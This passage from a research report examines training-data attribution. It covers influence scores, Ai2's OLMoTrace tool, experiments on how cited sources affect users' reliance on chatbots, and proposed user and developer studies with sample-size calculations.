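A description of the data would show the shortage of older patients before the model assessed anyone. Her doctor could then treat its predictions for older patients with more caution, much as the imagined applicant from India doubted the admissions model. But the description would not show that the shortage caused this mistake, or even that the model is worse for older patients. If the condition looks the same at 50 and at 84, the model may have learned enough from the younger patients' records.

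To find out, someone has to measure the model's accuracy separately for older patients, because the overall figure could easily hide a problem. If 1% of the test patients are over 80, a model that is right for 60% of them and 90.3% of the rest is still 90% accurate overall.

Whether the doctor's caution helps depends on the missing figure, which is the model's accuracy for older patients. Suppose she would diagnose 75% of these patients correctly without the model. If the model is right for 60% of them, she does 15 percentage points better by ignoring it than by following it. If it is right for 85%, she does 10 points worse by ignoring it, and the description of the training data would be the same in both cases.

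An attribution for the 84-year-old would instead list the training patients who most affected her prediction. The list might include an older patient who had the condition but was recorded as healthy, an error that a summary of 10,000 records would probably hide. It might also include many 50-year-olds for whom the same symptoms were harmless, which would give a developer a possible explanation to test.

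Influence scores can sometimes reveal that a group has too few training examples. In Koh and Liang's hospital model, the four children left in the training set had far more influence than any other patient on the prediction for a child the model had misjudged. Each member of a small group can have a large effect on predictions for that group. If a model estimates the risk for people over 80 from four patients, three of whom have the condition, its estimate is 75%, and removing the healthy patient raises it to 100%. With 400 patients, 300 of whom have the condition, removing one healthy patient raises the estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

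This clue appears only if the model treats older patients as a distinct group. If it doesn't use age, the most influential patients may all be younger, and the reader would have to notice that older patients are missing. That is hard to do from a short list, because even if influence had nothing to do with age, a list of ten patients would include nobody over 80 about 90% of the time.

The two explanations could also lead to different repairs. The description suggests collecting more records from older patients, while the attribution might lead a developer to correct a record she already has. She could combine the two explanations by adding up the influence scores within each age group, which would also suit the preference for groups of examples in the 2024 survey. She would still need the size of each group to interpret the totals. If the 100 older patients had a combined influence of 0.10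 and the 9,900 younger ones had 0.99, the younger group would have far more influence on the prediction, but each older patient would have ten times as much as each younger one.

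## What do chatbot users gain from seeing matches in the training data?

A chatbot learns from billions of documents, too many to describe on a page, and its user often wants to know about one sentence in one answer. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, added a tool called OLMoTrace to the website where people can chat with its OLMo language models. The tool highlights phrases in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows documents that contain them. There seems to be no published experiment on whether this helps ordinary users. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the sources that chatbots cite.

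### How OLMoTrace finds and shows matches

The largest model that OLMoTrace supported at its launch had 3.2 billion training documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens between them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe how the tool searches them in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A match must consist of whole words, must not run past the end of a sentence or line, and must not be part of a longer match.
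2. It keeps the matches with the rarest wording, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. For each of these, it fetches up to ten extracts from documents that contain the match. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with a standard search-engine formula that compares their words with the user's question and the chatbot's answer. It then colours each document and highlight to show high, medium or low relevance.

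Reading all the training data for every answer would make the first step far too slow, so Ai2 built an index in advance. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a passage that begins "the tern's forked tail", the program looks up where the passage would fall in the index and checks the entries on either side. One of these two entries must share the longest opening stretch with the passage. A lookup takes about 40 steps, and doubling the training data would add only one. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool found the matches and documents in 4.5 seconds on average.

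In the second step, the program multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in each match and ranks the matches from lowest product to highest. If one match has six tokens that each make up 1% of the training data, and another has three that each make up 0.001%, the products are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter match ranks first. Liu and colleagues also tried ranking matches by length, but this led to less relevant documents.

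Two features of this design could mislead a user. The second step keeps the rarest matches in each answer, so even an answer made of stock phrases gets highlights. A highlight can also cover a sentence that no document contains. If one document has "Arctic terns migrate from Greenland" and another has "from Greenland to Antarctica every year", the tool merges the two matches and highlights the whole sentence. Liu (2025) explains that this can happen in *Going beyond open data*, Ai2's announcement of the tool, but a user who sees only the highlight would not know.

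### What a match can tell a user

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. In this report's terms, the documents are nearest-neighbour examples, which the tool chooses by shared wording. Liu and colleagues used wording because influence functions take too much computation for trillions of tokens, and they assume that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential.

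The exact matches that a tool like OLMoTrace finds in the training data are not always necessary for a model's output, as an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) showed. It used 1,000 passages that an OLMo model with one billion parameters had memorised, meaning that the model could read 25 tokens and produce the next 25 exactly. The researchers replaced every training text that contained an exact copy of these passages and trained another model on the result. The new model could still complete a substantial share of the passages word for word. It may have learned them from near-copies, or they may have been easy to predict.

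Long matches also seem to be uncommon in answers to ordinary requests. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured them for a language model called Comma. With generic prompts, 7.7% of its texts shared at least 20 consecutive tokens (roughly 15 words) with the training data, and 0.9% shared at least 50. With no prompt, the figures were 67.2% and 17.7%. If OLMo behaves similarly, most highlights in a typical answer are short phrases, which the model could have learned from many documents or put together itself.

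A match is also weak evidence that a statement is true. If a chatbot says that ostriches bury their heads in the sand, the tool might find both pages that repeat this myth and pages that debunk it, because they contain the same words. The user has to read the pages to tell them apart.

Ai2's descriptions of the tool differ on this point. Liu's announcement says users can gain confidence in a statement by checking for themselves that the matching documents come from trusted sources. An Ai2 press release says users can "verify the sources behind key model outputs", which implies that the answer came from those documents. Someone who read only the press release could easily draw that conclusion, which the paper warns against.

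A web search can find newer and more reliable pages for checking facts, so training data are more useful for explaining odd outputs. Liu describes an OLMo model that gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its main training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from a later stage of training, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its next model. This help to developers is the clearest reported benefit of the tool.

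Matches may also help someone who wants to avoid copying. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. A writer who wants an original line can change it without knowing whether the model learned it from that document. The absence of a match is a less reliable sign that a line is original, because a close paraphrase of someone else's work would produce no match.

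### How well the tool works

Liu and colleagues tested how relevant the documents were to the same 98 conversations, which came from internal use of the OLMo models at Ai2. One expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document scored 1.90 on average, and the top five averaged 1.43.

They then found that scores from the language model GPT-4o correlated with the expert's at 0.73, and used GPT-4o's ratings to improve the tool's settings. With the tool's final settings, GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five. Nobody repeated the human ratings for this version. The scale also measures only topic, so a page that contains the same mistake as the chatbot could score 3.

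The paper reports no test with ordinary users, and later reports are informal. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes trying the tool with a newer model. He asked for a conference biography of himself, and the model wrongly stated that he worked at Anthropic and had co-founded a company called "co:here". The tool had matched one highlighted phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", to a document about another man. None of the documents looked relevant to Willison.

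This result comes from only one user and one prompt, but it is unsurprising given the tool's design. When a model invents a claim, the training data may not contain it, so the tool can match only the stock phrases around it. A user who took the lack of relevant documents as a warning would often be misled, because true statements in new wording would also lack matches.

### Experiments on cited sources

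Researchers have tested how people use the web links that many chatbots show, but these experiments are only indirect evidence about training matches. A good source contributed to the answer or supports it, whereas a training match may do neither, so people would probably gain less from matches than from links.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 308 people. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from an imaginary chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, meaning a paragraph of supporting details, and some came with three links. The table shows how often people's final answer agreed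 with Theta's:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as an aid to appropriate reliance should.

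Adding sources to a bare answer would therefore improve people's accuracy no matter how often the chatbot was right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong ones by 8.7. By the break-even formula given earlier, the explanation would improve accuracy only if the chatbot was right more than 57% of the time. Most chatbots are right more often than that on everyday questions, although people might behave differently with a more accurate chatbot.

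The links were probably closer to ideal sources than training matches would be. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the links. But the links resembled matches in that the linked pages had not produced the answers beside them, since Kim and colleagues took the answers from ChatGPT and most of the links from a separate request to the search engine Perplexity.

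Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The links may not explain all of this difference, because more careful people may click more. OLMoTrace takes at least as much effort, because users have to switch it on for each answer and then judge several documents.

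Several people also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers without links. If users treat highlights the same way, OLMoTrace could make almost any answer look better supported, since it nearly always finds something to highlight. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One of them, who knew a lot about language models, took a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Highlights labelled as coming from the training data would encourage that reading even more.

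Contradictions within an explanation helped people reject wrong answers without having to click on anything. In three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers, the details contradicted the answer. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. With only three such explanations, part of the difference may be due to the questions. Still, the difference suggests that a tool might help more by pointing out where a document disagrees with the answer than by highlighting the words they share.

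#### More detail, less trust

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more detailed display of sources would make people more careful. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA questioned a chatbot about four papers on Mars missions and edited drafts written by the same language model. Each person did two tasks, using a different interface for each. The ordinary interface let users click on a sentence to see the passage behind it. The other, PaperTrail, split the answer and the papers into separate claims, linked matching claims, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

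Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015), a gap of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.44). Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept, so someone who replaced 50 of a draft's 200 main words would score 0.75. Average reliance did not differ significantly, at 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = 0.31).

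The experiment can't show whether people who became suspicious should have done more about it. They were right to keep any sentence that was correct, and the researchers did not score whether they had corrected the drafts' mistakes. We also don't know whether the lower trust was justified. A list of omitted claims could lower trust in a good answer, since a short answer has to leave out most of a paper.

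The conditions may also have discouraged editing. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question, and people rated it as harder to use. The results exclude 12 people who finished the study, some because they barely used the interfaces and others because delays kept them from engaging with the information. OLMoTrace is much faster, but it also gives users a panel of extra text to read while they are trying to do something else.

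#### Facts and opinions

The benefit of showing sources may depend on the question. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the other came from the model's memory or from passages that covered only part of the topic. The explanations listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or described how much of the topic the answer covered.

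Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. However, the explanation of the worse answer often amounted to a warning, such as a note that the answer had no traceable origin, and workers could follow it without reading any passages. OLMoTrace gives no such warning when the model makes up an answer.

Łajewska and Balog report that listing the sources had the strongest effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. They base that limit on the workers' written comments, some of which said sources were unnecessary for subjective questions. The researchers mostly paired source lists with factual questions, so the experiment did not compare the same kind of explanation on factual and subjective questions.

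The counts do not clearly support the first part either. Source lists moved 23 of 100 choices from the worse answer to the better one, while linking each statement to a passage moved 27. Six of the workers also supplied 60% of the comparisons. Still, people may plausibly care less about sources when they ask for an opinion, and the same would probably apply to training matches.

#### Everyday conversations

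In real conversations, people often have nothing to inspect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots, the latest from October 2025. In exchanges where the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the chatbots' messages appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true gap may be smaller, because the records do not preserve everything that appeared on the screen.

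Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges, according to a language model that classified their replies. This suggests that people are more willing to question chatbots than the low click rate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues would imply. But asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" takes less effort than reading a document, and the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. The records do not show how often people checked elsewhere.

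### Readers and writers want different things

A tool that shows training documents also affects the people who wrote them. Wührl and colleagues identify five groups with a stake in attribution: creators, publishers, platforms such as Reddit, AI companies, and readers, including the chatbot's users. They treat creators and readers as the primary groups and the other three as intermediaries between them.

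The framework has three steps. The first is to choose a specific use, such as fact-checking, and identify the groups it affects. Those groups then negotiate what attribution should achieve. Finally, they decide which parts of an answer need attribution, what should count as a link to a source, and in what order the sources should appear.

Wührl and colleagues argue that no single method could suit everyone, because people value different things in their work. A programmer may want credit for an algorithm, an academic for a claim, and a novelist for a style or the structure of a plot. Matching exact words would often miss all of these. Creators can also be users of AI. Some writers, for instance, want payment when AI companies use their books but use AI-generated art themselves.

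The aims of a reader checking a fact can conflict with those of the writer who reported it. Suppose a local reporter discovers that a tern colony has lost half its nests, and 200 websites repeat a sentence from her article. A chatbot later produces the same sentence. The reader wants to know whether it is true, so the best document for him might be a wildlife agency's count, even if it uses different words. The reporter wants credit for the discovery, and perhaps a visit to her newspaper's site.

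OLMoTrace might not help either of them. It would miss the agency's count unless the wording matched. When more than ten documents match, it picks ten at random, so the original article would have only about a 5% chance of appearing for that sentence. Always showing the earliest document would help the reporter but not necessarily the reader, since the first report of an event is often less reliable than later ones.

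In the fact-checking example that Wührl and colleagues discuss, readers, creators and the AI company also have conflicting interests over money and presentation. Readers want the information for free, creators want a share of the revenue, and the AI company wants to keep all of it. Creators may also prefer exact quotations, which make it harder for the chatbot to misrepresent them, while readers may prefer a simple answer in the chatbot's own words.

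The framework makes these choices explicit but provides no way to settle them. Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of a real negotiation may reflect each group's power more than its interests, and that readers, the largest group, are the hardest to organise. They have not yet tried the framework with these groups, but suggest doing so through interviews and focus groups.

### Which providers disclose enough data?

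An outsider can build a tool like OLMoTrace only for a model whose training data are public. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), anyone can download all the data used to train and fine-tune the Olmo 3 models, and OLMoTrace works with these models. The announcement also names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss AI initiative's Apertus as projects that publish their training data, code and models.

There is good evidence that Ai2's disclosure is thorough. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from scratch, on different hardware and software, and matched the original's results on data neither model had trained on.

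Many other models are open only in the sense that people can download them. Their developers don't release the training data, so, as Willison points out, outsiders cannot audit what the models learned from. The companies behind the main commercial chatbots release neither the model nor the data. An outsider can search the web for a phrase from one of these chatbots' answers and find that it exists, but cannot tell whether the model trained on it.

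A company could offer such a tool without publishing its training data, by searching the data privately and showing users only short extracts. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work with any language model if the provider has access to the full training data, and they have released the core of the software. They also warn that the tool can expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material. A company facing lawsuits over its training data would have an obvious reason not to show users where its chatbot's words appear in that data.

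So far, the reported benefits of open data have gone mainly to researchers. For example, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the team used influence functions to study which kinds of training documents contribute to a model's social reasoning. In November 2026, Ai2 listed other discoveries that its open releases had made possible, including discoveries of unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. It credited all of them to independent researchers and did not mention any chatbot users who had checked an answer.

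## What studies would close the gap?

These experiments leave open whether influential examples help end-users tell right outputs from wrong ones, and whether they help developers repair faulty data. The two study designs proposed below combine methods that researchers have so far used separately.

### An experiment with end-users

Participants would identify seabirds in photographs with help from a classifier that labels each bird "gull" or "tern". With only two labels, rejecting one means choosing the other, so every final answer is either right or wrong.

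People who can identify the bird themselves may ignore the examples, and people who know nothing about birds may be unable to use them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested language models' explanations on people in between. They asked high-school graduates to judge answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most of the graduates could follow the problems but not solve them. The equivalent here would be people interested in wildlife who identify 55 to 75% of gulls and terns correctly in a short entry test.

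Each participant would then do the following:

1. Label 20 practice photographs, seeing the classifier's label and then the right answer each time. This shows people how often the classifier is wrong.
2. Label 40 test photographs without feedback. For each one, choose a label alone, look at the classifier's label and any examples, and choose a final label.
3. Collect a bonus for each right final answer. Palod and colleagues paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave people a reason to think about every case.

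The classifier would be right on 60%, 75% or 90% of the photographs, depending on the group, and participants would know the figure. Two levels could show that accuracy matters, but a third helps show whether the effect changes steadily with accuracy or only near one end of the range.

Training three classifiers would repeat a problem with the water-pipe experiment, where the weaker network may also have had worse examples. A cleaner design uses one classifier and varies how many of its mistakes people see. *Play MNIST For Me!* did this with a network that classified about 99% of digits correctly, by collecting mistakes from several training runs and mixing them in at rates of up to 60%. The mistakes and examples are then of the same kind at every error rate. But this design tests only the effect of how often a model errs, and a poor model may differ from a good one in other ways.

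Within each accuracy level, one group would see no examples. Three other groups would each see three training photographs that share the label the classifier has just given. One group would see random photographs, another the nearest neighbours, and the third the influential examples, meaning those whose removal would most reduce the classifier's confidence in its label. All three groups would see the same caption, "The classifier learned from these photographs", so that only the choice of photographs differs.

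| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random examples and nothing | The effect of showing any photographs of the species |
| Nearest neighbours and random examples | The value of resemblance |
| Influential examples and random examples | The value of choosing by influence |
| Influential examples and nearest neighbours | Whether influence does more for readers than resemblance |
| Any of these at 60%, 75% and 90% accuracy | Whether the effect depends on the model's accuracy |

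The random examples show whether seeing any examples at all persuades people. If seeing three random gulls makes people more willing to accept the label "gull", whether it is right or wrong, then a similar rise with influential examples is not due to their influence. Random gulls might also teach people what a gull looks like, so that they accept more right labels and fewer wrong ones. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen could not measure either effect with their ImageNet and dog photographs, because every group saw random examples.

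The influential examples should come from actual retraining, so that nobody can blame a poor result on an approximation. A small classifier makes this practical. One option is a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) that uses image features from a fixed network, with the usual penalty on large weights. Training then always leads to the same solution, so retraining it 2,000 times on a set of 2,000 photographs, leaving out a different one each time, gives the exact leave-one-out effect of each photograph.

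### What to measure

The experiment would record five outcomes:

- acceptance of right outputs: how often the final answer matches the classifier when the classifier is right
- acceptance of wrong outputs: how often it matches when the classifier is wrong
- the difference between these two rates, which shows how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones
- final accuracy: the share of final answers that are right
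- time spent on each photograph

Palod and colleagues used a different main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Each of their five groups had 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Four of the eight problems were the same for everybody and the rest came at random from a larger set, so the results did not depend on a few hand-picked problems. The table adds the difference between the acceptance rates to their published figures:

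| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

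Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures do not support this well. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute to those participants' limited knowledge of the subject. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, as one would expect if the reasoning had improved their judgement. The groups were also small, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about one standard error, even if every answer was independent.

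False trust is also a poor measure for comparing models of different accuracy. Someone who accepts 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones has a false trust of 42% when the model is right half the time, but 7% when it is right 90% of the time, even though her judgement is the same. Comparing the two acceptance rates directly avoids this problem.

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough either. In the study, 139 people saw a photograph, its correct label and an explanation, but not the model's answer, and judged whether the model had been right. It had been right half the time. People were correct in 56% of cases with one kind of heat map, SHAP, and in 60% with another, Grad-CAM. But SHAP seems to have made people suspicious of the model, while Grad-CAM seems to have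 made them trusting. People with SHAP recognised 78% of the model's mistakes and only 34% of its right answers, while people with Grad-CAM recognised 42% of the mistakes and 78% of the right answers.

Hiding the model's answer, which stops people from judging it by their own knowledge alone, would not work here because a row of photographs labelled "gull" would reveal the answer. In the same study, people who saw only the model's confidence scores judged 70% of cases correctly, more than with any heat map. An extra group that sees the classifier's confidence but no photographs would therefore be a demanding comparison for any kind of example.

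The first answers distinguish people who switched to the model's answer from people who already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that exclude this prior agreement: how often people who start out wrong switch to the model's right answer, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the model is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used this approach.

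Studies should treat ratings of helpfulness as a secondary measure at most. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the full reasoning helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not.

### How many people?

Suppose that people accept 60% of wrong labels without examples and 50% with them. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent decisions each group needs:

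$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference if it exists).

Testing whether the effect depends on the model's accuracy takes more decisions. Suppose examples reduce acceptance of wrong labels by ten points at 60% accuracy and have no effect at 90%. The test subtracts one effect from the other, which doubles the variance because both are uncertain. Each cell (one display at one level of accuracy) then needs about 770 decisions. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the same rule for effects that disappear and says more decisions are needed when an effect only shrinks. If the ten-point effect fell by 70%, to three points, each cell would need about 1,540 decisions, four times the number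 needed to test the ten-point effect alone.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, uses the example of an effect that is 25 in one group and 15 in another. Detecting the difference of 10 takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect of 20. A study with 80% power to detect the average would have only 10% power to detect the difference, and statistically significant estimates of the difference would exaggerate it more than threefold on average.

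Decisions by the same person are not independent, since some people accept almost everything. Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample by a "design effect" of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. Here *m* is the number of decisions per person, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. With an assumed ICC of 0.1, the numbers are:

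| Classifier's accuracy | Wrong labels each person sees | Design effect | People per display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 2.5 | 121 |
| 75% | 10 | 1.9 | 147 |
| 90% | 4 | 1.3 | 251 |

For four displays, this comes to 2,076 people. The accurate classifier needs the most people because each person sees few of its mistakes. If the ICC were 0.2, the total would be nearly 2,900.

To test whether examples improve people's judgement more at one accuracy than at another, a study would need to compare the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs across displays and accuracy levels. Adding the comparison between right and wrong outputs would normally double the required sample size again. But each person supplies both rates, so subtracting one from the other cancels out a general habit of accepting labels. If that habit is the only reason one person's decisions resemble each other,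 about 75, 95 and 200 people per display would be enough to detect a ten-point change. The larger sample leaves some room for differences in people's skill.

Photographs also vary, and a few misleading photographs of terns could distort the results for a whole group. Each person should see a different selection from a large pool, and the analysis should allow for differences between photographs as well as between people. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used this kind of analysis. Its planned sample was 53 people in each of six groups, based on a medium-sized effect. In the study proposed here, 53 people would see a total of only 212 wrong labels at 90% accuracy, which is too few even for the simple comparison.

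A pilot should come first, because the noise varies greatly between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents open-source software for running explanation studies, estimated from its own results that detecting differences between six conditions would take 154 people for a task based on German credit records and 22,395 for another dataset. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using a pilot to estimate variability and drop-out but not the effect itself, because a small pilot measures the effect too imprecisely.

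### An experiment with developers

The developers' experiment would use a larger set of bird photographs with several species. The researchers would plant a fault in the training data, so they could score each diagnosis as right or wrong, unlike Nguyen and colleagues in their 2024 survey. Each developer would work on four versions of the data in random order:

| Planted fault | How to plant it | How to test the repaired model |
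|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel a third of the terns on sand as gulls | Accuracy on new photographs of terns on sand |
| A misleading mark | Add a photographer's watermark to half of the gulls | How often adding the watermark to a tern changes its label to "gull" |
| A missing group | Remove every young tern | Accuracy on new photographs of young terns |
| None | Leave the data alone | How much good data the developer removes or changes |

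These faults are realistic. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* notes that wrong labels and outliers are common when data come from the web and non-experts label them on a small budget. Labarta and colleagues describe a real classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. The missing group should be the hardest of these faults for TDA. The dataset without faults is necessary because, in an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, influential examples made people warier of sound models too.

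All participants would get the data, a list of the model's mistakes and the same AI coding assistant, since few developers now work without one. One group would get nothing else. Another would get simpler search tools that sort photographs by loss, find nearest neighbours and filter by label or location. The attribution group would get ranked sets of influential examples, with the estimated effect of removing, relabelling or reweighting each set. Developers in the 2024 survey wanted this kind of information.

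Developers would have 30 minutes for each dataset and the same computing budget, which would also cover any computation the tools use. They would first write down what they thought was wrong. They could then delete or relabel photographs, or add up to 200 from a separate pool, and retrain the model up to five times. Finally, the researchers would retrain the model on each developer's version of the data from several random starting points and test it on photographs the developer had never seen. This would avoid a problem in the diabetes study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, where participants could keep whichever version did best on the test data.

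For the faults that lower accuracy on one kind of photograph, a simple score for the repair is the share of the lost accuracy that the developer recovers:

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the changes} - \text{accuracy with the fault}}{\text{accuracy with clean data} - \text{accuracy with the fault}}$$

If the faulty model correctly labels 60% of terns on sand, a clean model 90% and the developer's version 84%, the developer has recovered 24 of the 30 lost percentage points, which gives a score of 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The researchers might count any score of 0.8 or higher as a successful repair. The watermark test can use the same formula, replacing accuracy with the share of terns that keep their label.

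The researchers would also measure accuracy on all other photographs. Suppose terns on sand make up 5% of the photographs that users submit, and the developer improved accuracy on them by deleting so many gull photographs from the training data that accuracy on everything else fell by 4 points. The repair would add 1.2 points to overall accuracy and the side effect would subtract 3.8, so users would be better off without the repair.

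A developer can repair a fault without understanding it. Paulo and colleagues, for example, changed a model's behaviour without learning why the influential examples mattered. Raters should therefore score the written diagnoses without knowing which tools each developer had. Each developer should also predict the result of a few changes to the data, such as removing all photographs from one beach, before the researchers make them.

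If half of the developers with search tools repaired a fault and three quarters of those with attributions did, the formula above gives 55 people per group, or 165 for all three groups. Detecting a smaller benefit, from 60% to 70%, would take more than 350 per group. Averaging over the three faults reduces the number of people needed, because each person then supplies three results. But the average could hide that a tool helps greatly with wrong labels and not at all with missing data, so the researchers should also report each fault separately.

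### Are such studies worth running?

The most obvious objection is cost. Palod and colleagues paid participants up to $5 for about 20 minutes. If the bird experiment took half an hour at the same rate, its 2,076 end users would cost around $16,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees. That sample is nearly seven times the average of 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. At $120 for a two-hour session, 165 developers would cost about $20,000. These are substantial sums for a university group, but several experiments too small to detect the effect would waste more money than one adequate experiment. A group with less money could drop an accuracy level or a display, which is better than keeping all 12 cells with too few people in each.

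Critics can also object that the tasks are artificial. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices or crowd workers, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Task difficulty can also change the result. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and highlighting its path reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes. The proposed task is close to real use for hobby birdwatchers, who use classifiers to identify birds, but it cannot replace a test with doctors. One session also cannot show how reliance changes over months.

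The accept-or-reject format suits classifiers better than chatbots, whose answers can be partly right. A version for language models could use factual questions with known answers and an open model whose training data are public. Participants would see either no documents, random documents on the same topic, the most similar documents or the most influential ones. Retraining a large model to measure influence exactly would be impractical, so a poor result could be due to errors in the attribution method.

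Attribution methods may also change before the results appear. Using exact leave-one-out effects largely addresses this problem for the end-user experiment, because a better approximation of those effects could at most reproduce the examples participants have already seen. A method that measures something else, such as the influence of groups, would need a new test. If the researchers publish their photographs, software and analysis, others can easily add a new display, but they should also recruit a new comparison group because people's experience of AI changes too.

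#### AI stand-ins for participants

Some researchers hope to replace participants with language models. TDA research already uses models as judges. *LoRIF* used one to rate the relevance of the top training example for 1,000 queries per model, and took the ratings as a sign that the examples would be easier for people to inspect. The paper acknowledges that the judge may have systematic preferences.

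*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It checks whether 14 models that can process images rank the explanations in five studies as the human participants did. Matching people's rankings is easier than predicting the acceptance rates needed here. A stand-in could rank nearest neighbours above random examples, as people might, and still be wrong about whether either display helps.

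*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that simulated users given the same description can end up representing different people when they see different versions of a product. A simulated beginner who sees three labelled photographs of terns might start to answer like an expert, and researchers would wrongly credit the photographs with the improvement. Describing the simulated people more fully reduces this problem. However, in tests of where people would click on an interface, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found misleading clicks and reasoning, and detailed descriptions made only a superficial difference.

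A more basic difficulty is that this experiment depends on human limits, such as failing to see that a bird is a tern or feeling reassured by three similar photographs. A model that recognises terns easily would have to imitate those failures accurately, and only data from people can show whether it does. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) suggests, as a sensible minimum, that a simulated person should predict answers better than a simple table of what people of the same age, sex and so on usually say.

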